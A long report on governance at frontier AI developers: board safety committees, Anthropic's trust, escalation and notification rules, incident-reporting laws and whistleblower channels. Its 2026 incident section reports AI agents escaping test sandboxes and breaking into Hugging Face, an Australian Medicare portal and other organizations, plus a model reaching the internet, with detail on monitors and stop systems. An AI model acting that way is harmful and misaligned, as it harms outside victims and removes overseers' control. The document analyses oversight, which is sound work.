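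OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and campaigners who monitor OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, asked the company to release the relevant language and explain what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. That definition could be as important as the approval right, because a committee that can veto only safety decisions can't block a launch that management classifies as a product decision.

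The memorandum also restricts what directors may consider. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier Heron example, a two-month delay cost the developer $80 million in sales, while its own expected loss from a disaster was $5 million. Directors who followed OpenAI's rule would leave out the $80 million and count the whole $100 million of expected damage to society. But a director could sincerely believe that the mission depends on OpenAI's revenue, and so count the lost sales anyway.

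### What the committee has done

The best public evidence that anyone above a chief executive has used such a power comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

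This is evidence against the view that the committee has no real power. It also suggests that releases did wait for the committee's final review, which fits the approval right in the contract. But the review does not name the delayed models, explain what worried the committee, or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company.

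The committee's power to halt releases did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents did the damage during testing, before any release. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on testing if it had known there was a problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

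The committee's members are part-time directors, and the same review found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. In August they would have had to weigh Astra's results on browser attacks, its refusal rates and the reliability of a new monitoring system. Directors without their own staff mostly read what the company's employees write for them. Christiano has spent years evaluating frontier models, which should help, but he is only one person.

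OpenAI could fix this quickly. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to free staff and services from the business, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board may not see the need, though. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same case that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but it is still an odd way to describe the organization that can halt a release.

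### How Anthropic's directors get their seats

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit owns or controls it. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them answer to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to supply that accountability. The company's 2026 prospectus divides its stock into five classes, which NDTV Profit sets out:

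| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote a share, and 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the directors that the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
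| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The board has seven seats, so the trust fills four and the founders control the election of the other three. Class F consists of a single share. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote it, so any four of them can settle a general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each have one of the seven co-founder votes.

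The founders' actual share of the votes is above 50.1% because they also own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their individual holdings, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them in October 2026, CNA reported. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in fields that include AI safety. None of these four made a career in AI safety, so they depend heavily on what others tell them about the models.

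The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These details come from the prospectus, as reported by Reuters in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Narasimhan has useful experience, because Novartis has to persuade regulators that its products are safe. But the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee. When a decision needs approval from above the two executives, the policy requires it from the whole board and the trust. The committee can presumably read the Risk Reports and question management, but nothing in the policy lets it hold up a launch by itself.

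Because the trust controls most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so a trust meant to check the founders has helped one of them take part in nominating directors. OpenAI promised California that its nominating committee would consist only of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists.

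### What the trust can do about a model

Electing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about one model. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in April 2026, gave the trust some quicker ways to do so. Anthropic must brief it regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report or any section of it, and the review can be public or private. Anthropic chooses the reviewers but needs the trust's approval, while it only has to consult the board.

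The trustees' right to request a review is useful because they can exercise it without waiting for the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret the policy. The policy's other trigger for a full review depends on whether a model counts as "highly capable", which he will have to interpret after November's determination. If the trustees want someone independent to examine the evidence on automated research, they can ask, and Anthropic has promised to comply.

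The review would still come after the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, while the company keeps using and selling the models. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. That would be much better, because the trustees would read the company's argument alongside an expert's criticism of it.

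Except for reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, these powers let Anthropic's trust see information and question the company. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust has no published power to order a halt to a release. It also doesn't seem to have used its new powers publicly, since neither it nor Anthropic has announced a review that the trustees requested.

The trust has a mixed record of using its older power to choose directors. It chose only one before the end of 2024, when it was probably entitled to choose more. The trust now has its majority and could become more active, but outsiders have little evidence of how the trustees would behave in a serious disagreement with the founders.

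### Could stockholders change or ignore the trust?

Critics noticed early that the trust might not be as secure as it looked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argued that stockholders could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, on terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. The factual part of this was correct. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, the founding documents allow amendment in three ways:

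- the trustees and the stockholders agree
- the trustees and the directors agree, which works only until the trust can elect a majority of the board
- a supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, with or without the trustees

The drafters meant the supermajority vote as a "failsafe". The trust was a new kind of institution, and the vote let investors protect themselves if its five trustees misused their control of the board. The worry was that investors would use it for other purposes, such as removing trustees who had cost them money.

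Anthropic's new share structure makes that fear much less plausible. Assuming the threshold is two-thirds of the general votes and the founders' special share counts, outside investors could not reach it if the founders opposed them, because together they hold less than 49.9%. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, about a third of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would supply part of that. If the threshold were 75%, they would need about half of the Class A votes.

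So the founders can block any attempt to weaken the trust, and might be able to lead one. That is reassuring for anyone who trusts them more than the stock market, but less so for anyone who wants the trust to restrain the founders, since any change the trustees oppose would need the founders' agreement. Stokel-Walker concludes that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties, which seems right, though the founders' agreement would be the hardest to do without.

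The forum post also raised a clause that lets the company and long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. This is probably less alarming, because it normally means they can go to court if the trustees break the agreement.

The trust's powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy are much less secure than those that come from its share. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its agreement. A majority of directors could therefore vote at a single meeting to abolish the trust's right to request reviews. But the trust elects a majority of the board and could replace those directors, so they would be unwise to try this while the trustees were paying attention.

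Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share will one day disappear. The prospectus says that such provisions preserve flexibility "if circumstances change", and that directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules. Those rules predate the trust, which Anthropic created because it thought they weren't enough.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's board can dismiss Amodei. If the trustees wanted him out, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who are a majority of the seven-member board. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, though the new ones might also refuse. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't stop this, because it doesn't count in elections for the trust's seats.

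The trust's directors would also have to justify the dismissal themselves. Like the other three, they have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and its public purpose. They are not required to disregard financial interests on safety questions, as the memorandum requires of OpenAI's directors. Their duty would allow them to fire a reckless chief executive, but it would also allow timid directors to keep him. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, so investors could hardly claim to be surprised by a dismissal.

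At OpenAI, the board of the business can dismiss Altman. If its directors refused to, the Foundation's board could replace them. Most directors sit on both boards, so the same people would usually be deciding in either case. The safety committee can stop a model but can't dismiss anybody. The old nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, so the legal power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't guarantee that the dismissal will last.

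Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is a division of Alphabet, and its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google DeepMind's safety councils can withhold approval under its 2025 framework, but company leaders run them. Alphabet's board also oversees search, advertising and cloud businesses. It could order a model held back, but Alphabet has not publicly given any group of directors power over model releases like that of OpenAI's committee.

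Meta has an ordinary board, which can in theory dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he controls most of the stockholder votes and could replace directors who tried. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts and has no say over the release of AI models. Anyone who wants to stop a model at Meta has to persuade the leadership team described in its framework or Zuckerberg himself.

### What outside rules ask of boards

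Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It could matter most at the companies that have no board safety committee. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and President Trump said only that he would name somebody to oversee it.

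The European Union has asked for more detail. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in July 2025.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, companies must assign four jobs: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the process works. A company is presumed to comply on oversight if it gives that job to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. OpenAI's committee clearly fits that description, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee probably does too.

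Under the code, monitoring should normally go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't also in charge of the research or products that create the risk. This is more awkward for Anthropic, because Jared Kaplan was chief science officer when he became the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic would do better to give monitoring to someone else. The code also lets companies meet the commitment in other ways by fitting the roles to their own structure.

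The code also asks boards to ensure that the people in these jobs have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This requires more of OpenAI than having a part-time committee, and the company could show that it meets this test by publishing how many people work for Kolter.

Oversight duties and adequate staff do not give a board committee a veto. Under the code, the committee is meant to oversee the company's processes, and the company decides who approves each model. Heron's developer could probably satisfy this part of the code with a committee that first hears about the release nine days afterward, provided the committee has a clear mandate and enough staff to read the file.

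## Rules for escalation and notification

Heron's board committee heard about the release nine days late because nobody had a duty to tell it sooner. An escalation rule creates that duty by requiring that a decision or information go to a higher or outside authority when a stated condition is met.

Suppose the developer had adopted a rule that if outside testers get past a filter in under a hundred hours, the head of testing must tell the board committee within one working day, and nobody may release the model until the committee replies. The rule has a trigger, a sender, a recipient, a deadline, and an instruction about whether work stops in the meantime. The testers got past Heron's filter within sixty hours, so the committee would have heard before Tuesday and the developer would have had to delay the launch.

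If an escalation rule doesn't name who must report a test result, five people who saw it could each assume that somebody else had passed it on. If the rule sets no deadline, the news could wait until the committee's next regular meeting. If it lets work continue, customers might already be using the model when the committee is warned, even if the warning arrives on time. The trigger is usually the hardest part to write. Anyone can check whether testers needed fewer than a hundred hours, but if the trigger is "serious weaknesses", someone has to judge what is serious, and that is often the person who would have to deliver the bad news.

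### The companies' own rules

The Google DeepMind rows describe its 2025 framework.

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | Does work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report | They tell the board and the trust | "Promptly" | No |
| Anthropic: marginal risk | The argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | The board and the trust must approve the report | None | The report waits, but the policy doesn't mention models already in use |
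| Anthropic: internal models | The company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The company tells the public | 30 days | No |
| OpenAI: fast track | A risk of severe harm develops rapidly | The company asks the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review | None | Not automatically |
| OpenAI: Critical capability | A model reaches the Critical level | No sender or recipient | None | Yes, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
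| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | A model reaches a preset warning level in tests | The company takes a response plan to a governance body | None | General release waits for an adequate safety case |
| Google DeepMind: governments | A model reaches a capability threshold and poses a serious uncontrolled risk | The company "aims" to tell the authorities | None | Not stated |

Only one of these rules sets a deadline in days, and the thirty-day period begins when Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier. If staff were unsure for two months before that, those months would not count. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports have a firmer trigger, since they must cover any internal model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

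OpenAI gives a change in its understanding of a model's safety as an example of when the fast track applies. Leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, so the fast track mostly gets leadership advice sooner and wouldn't stop a hasty release.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level of real concern, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, so that staff should have time to prepare after a warning. This is better than setting the trigger at the Critical Capability Level, provided that staff test often enough to detect when a model is between the two levels.

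Its rule on notifying governments applies much later, only once the company concludes that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". By then the company would already have failed to contain the danger, and officials would probably want to hear when the model reached the alert threshold. Still, neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Responsible Scaling Policy contains a general promise to tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold.

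### When a competitor is less careful

Anthropic's marginal-risk rule has two triggers. The first applies if the company determines that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead "based partly" on what competitors are doing. The Risk Report must then do four more things:

- compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors
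- explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment
- set out any benefits of continuing
- describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation

The second trigger, a "major role" for the argument, is the one that sends the report to the board and the trust for approval.

The difference between "partly" and "major" is open to interpretation. Suppose a report gives three reasons for accepting the risk of sabotage: good monitoring, the model's limited abilities, and the similar models that rivals already sell. Anthropic could ask whether the case would hold without the third reason. If it wouldn't, the rivals' models play a major role. Drafters could put their answer in the report, where the board and the trust could dispute it. The policy has no such test, so the executives can judge for themselves whether they lose sole control of the decision.

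The policy's appendix sets rules for what Anthropic must do when competitors are more careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall standard, and delay its own work until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay its work.

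The delay therefore depends on every relevant competitor being careful, so one reckless company can end it. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also say publicly that it is making the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer, sharing information to support that last claim.

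If a rival's filter stopped 60% of dangerous requests and Heron's stopped 95%, a duty only to stay more protective than the rival would let Heron's developer weaken its filter until it stopped just 61%. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company itself judges whether it meets that condition. If several developers had the same rule, each could loosen its safeguards slightly and honestly conclude that its own step was too small to matter. A limit on the total reduction, measured from the original standard, would keep these small steps from adding up to a large one.

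The advantage of OpenAI's rule over Anthropic's is that outsiders can check the comparison with the rival. But the framework doesn't require the announcement to come before the weaker safeguards take effect, or approval from anyone above the chief executive. A developer could sensibly require both.

### Legal deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

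- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

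The first three require actual harm, so a near miss counts only if it fits the fourth.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The state could learn from these summaries about dangers that never appear in a system card. In July, for example, OpenAI described how it had redeployed an internal model with new monitoring after the model pursued misaligned actions. The public won't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

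The EU's code of practice sets different deadlines for an initial report to the EU's AI Office:

| What the incident led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

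The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for the EU code. One incident could therefore trigger a separate reporting deadline for each company, under different definitions of an incident. Staff assess potential incidents under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, notify "appropriate internal teams", and report to authorities within the legal deadlines.

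OpenAI must present material changes in the framework's text to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework does not require staff to tell the committee about an incident. The unpublished response plan may require this.

### What happened in 2026

| Date | Event | Who heard |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in which its models broke into outside organizations during tests | Nobody outside, as far as is publicly known |
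| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | Nobody; OpenAI doesn't yet know |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI recognizes the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, which goes public within days |
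| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its models' intrusions into three organizations | The public |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access | OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | The public |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare access | Australia's government |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents and a new disclosure rule | The public |
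| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | OpenAI's responders, then the public by 25 September |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | The public learns later |

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes the agents as running with reduced safeguards so that staff could fully test their hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so notification rules would have made little difference at first.

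OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but it is easier to build a system that catches an attack when engineers already know how the attack went.

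If the incident counted under California's law, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, fifteen days after discovering it. Whether it counted is debatable. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so it would have to fall under the category for models that deceive their developers. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of a sandbox isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI could also argue that the incident was exempt because it happened during a test. The state could answer that the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and that this test was designed to elicit hacking of a practice target.

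The EU's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July if it applied. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, which seems to fit, but OpenAI could argue that an internal test of an unreleased model falls outside it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines did not cover a separate incident involving OpenAI and a German wiki.

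OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it filed a report in either place. It had publicly acknowledged its role by 23 July, before either deadline, so the law probably did little to speed up the disclosure.

#### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI used "we" in its announcements about its August pause, so they do not show who made the decision. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". He clearly supported the pause, but he may have ordered it himself, accepted the advisory group's recommendation, or acted after pressure from the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI began moving the paused work to more secure systems, it put safety and alignment projects first but did not name who would approve each restart.

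The public record is better for 20 September, when staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. Business Today reported that a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, so most of the delay came from deciding to stop the run or from carrying out that decision.

OpenAI has since dealt with the second of those. Under a system called Control Room, the software that runs a model must request permission before generating a response, which is refused if someone has stopped the task. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language article, reports that a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request for frontier research models until it recovers.

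The monitor, itself an AI model, can also order the stop. This is the strongest escalation rule in any of these cases, because work stops before the recipient has read the message. It causes more false alarms, but restarting a training run is a much smaller problem than investigating a break-in at another company.

OpenAI also halted training of all its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to The Insider. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It doesn't appear to have said who ordered that wider halt or who ended it. The decision to restart deserves at least as much attention as the decision to halt, since by then the emergency has passed and the delay is costing money.

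Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. According to TechCrunch, the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is poor evidence of how Anthropic escalates an incident.

#### Medicare and the slow notices

OpenAI told Australia's government about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, and at least ten and possibly as many as forty days after learning of it. Until an organization knows about an intrusion, it can't check which records the intruder saw, change its passwords or warn anyone affected. It is reasonable to investigate briefly before notifying the victim, because a vague or mistaken warning wastes the victim's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional notice.

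Long delays in disclosure seem to be common. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The list excludes incidents that companies never disclosed, so it probably understates the problem.

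Anthropic was slow by the same measure. Anadolu Agency reported that the intrusions Anthropic disclosed on 30 July dated back to April, so the longest delay was at least three months. Anthropic volunteered the information ten days after OpenAI's discovery. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no deadline for telling the public or the affected organizations about an incident.

California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company notified dozens of organizations about intrusions by its agents, and that most of these cases had not been public. Inc. Russia reported that some involved employees' personal data. If the allegation is right, OpenAI often told the victims, but the public and other possible targets knew much less. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that all large developers face these risks.

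### OpenAI's disclosure rule

Under a rule OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and the safety and alignment teams then put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to disclose ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September had happened the previous October.

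Four days later, OpenAI had an incident to which it could apply the rule. The model reached the internet on a Sunday, and the company had made the incident public by Friday, within the shortest deadline.

The break-in at Hugging Face and the Medicare access would probably both have gone on the slowest track, because they involved third parties. The rule is therefore least definite about incidents that harm other people. OpenAI has a reason for this, since publishing details of a security hole before its owner fixes it could invite more attacks. Fried and Sabin report that the company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

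The risk of inviting attacks is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim, who has to fix the vulnerability. OpenAI could add a second deadline: when staff first have good reason to think an agent has entered someone else's system, they must tell the owner within 72 hours, even if they don't yet know how the agent got in.

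## Internal channels for reporting breaches

An escalation rule fails if the person required to pass on bad news keeps it to herself. Reporting channels exist for a colleague who saw the same evidence and may be the only person left to report it.

The evaluator who believes her company never ran a test required by its safety framework first needs enough information to check. At Anthropic, the Risk Report may give her that. At OpenAI, staff can request summaries of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but these are unlikely to show that a test is missing.

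### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared companies in November 2025. It has since published one for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's update log, a revision released to staff in February 2026 and to the public in March added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations.

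The informal inquiry suits an evaluator who isn't sure a breach occurred, because she can ask whether the test was compulsory before she accuses anyone. The risk is that the matter may end there if the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) answers that the test was optional. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't make clear whether an inquiry that never became a report would appear in the quarterly updates to the board.

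Employees can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The first published version of the whistleblowing policy used NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must go to at least one director. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports alongside the RSO. An executive who doesn't report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive, so extending the rule to cover both would be an easy improvement.

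Anthropic must promptly investigate each report, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. It also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It doesn't specify who investigates, so the officer might end up reviewing their own ruling.

AIWI noted that the first version of Anthropic's policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left violations of law and other misconduct to policies that the company hadn't published. But it seemed to open the channel to research partners and evaluation organizations as well as employees.

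### Reporting a breach at OpenAI

OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January, covers employees, interns and contractors. It sorts their reports into two kinds and treats them quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Breaking the law; intentionally breaking a company policy on AI safety | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework; weak safeguards; gaps in the launch process |
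| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Global Security Investigations or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion with colleagues, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| What OpenAI does | Investigators gather documents and interview people | The Compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts |
| What it tries to establish | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with sufficient information |
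| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | No deadline |
| Who else may hear | The Audit Committee, if the allegation is serious | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee |

The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, and OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify the sender. Compliance can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the system, which helps because a first report is often too vague to act on.

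The evaluator's complaint could go on either track. If the testing team forgot the test, her complaint is a safety concern, and OpenAI states that its review of such concerns "is not considered a formal investigation". If somebody skipped the test on purpose, she is reporting misconduct. She probably doesn't know which happened, and it would take an investigation to find out. The policy doesn't explain how a case moves from one track to the other.

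The 2026 text is narrower here than the old one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed violations of company policies on safe AI development without requiring intent. OpenAI did add the broad category of safety concerns, which lets staff report a danger even if nobody broke a rule. It is sensible to handle these concerns more lightly, because many are disagreements between competent people about uncertain evidence, and an accusatory process would discourage staff from raising them. But noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework fits that category poorly, because whether a required test took place is a question of fact. Finding that the right people knew the test had not taken place would not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

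OpenAI's directors will hear about a safety concern if Compliance decides to escalate it. The policy does not guarantee them a regular count of concerns, so they may not know how many Compliance has closed.

Staff may also go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy points them to the California attorney general's hotline for breaches of the state's AI law. These authorities don't include journalists or private safety organizations. An appendix for the European Union says the law there may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report.

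### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) tabulates company answers, and xAI appears to have replied that it had a policy but kept it private. Meta isn't among the five companies in the table. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published a policy written for AI safety concerns, although Alphabet and Meta both have public codes of conduct that invite staff to report wrongdoing.

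When policies are private, an engineer choosing between two employers can't compare their protections, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has quietly weakened its own. A private policy can still be good, and employees are the people who most need to read it. But AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their company's policy, and publication would give them another way to find it.

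### What the law adds

A company's promise not to retaliate may give employees little protection in court. AIWI explains that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so management can dismiss them for almost any reason. AIWI also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to the government, since most employees presumably report to their own company first.

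California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives enforceable protection to "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

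Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share disclosures and responses with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's own text on safety concerns, in which the company promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. Because of the rules, Google, Meta and xAI should now have anonymous channels too, regardless of what they publish.

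If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps employees a great deal because employers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing.

The Act protects reports about violations of the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic make their commitments under it in documents separate from their main frameworks. An evaluator who reports a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would therefore have to show reason to believe that the breach created a catastrophic danger, and a missing test might not be enough. A recruiter or salesperson who learned of the breach wouldn't be covered.

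No federal statute appears to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal securities law protects employees who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about suspected violations. That could help someone who thinks a company has misled investors about safety, but it could be less useful to someone worried about a danger that no investor document mentions.

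#### The dispute of 2024

OpenAI's current policy grew out of a dispute over what former staff could say. In May 2024 it emerged that the company had asked departing employees to sign restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, reportedly under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

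Current and former AI staff then published the Right to Warn letter. According to TechRepublic, its demands included an end to non-disparagement agreements and a way to raise concerns anonymously with companies, regulators and independent organizations. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to scrutinize the agreements, HRKatha (2024) reported. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms and published its Raising Concerns Policy.

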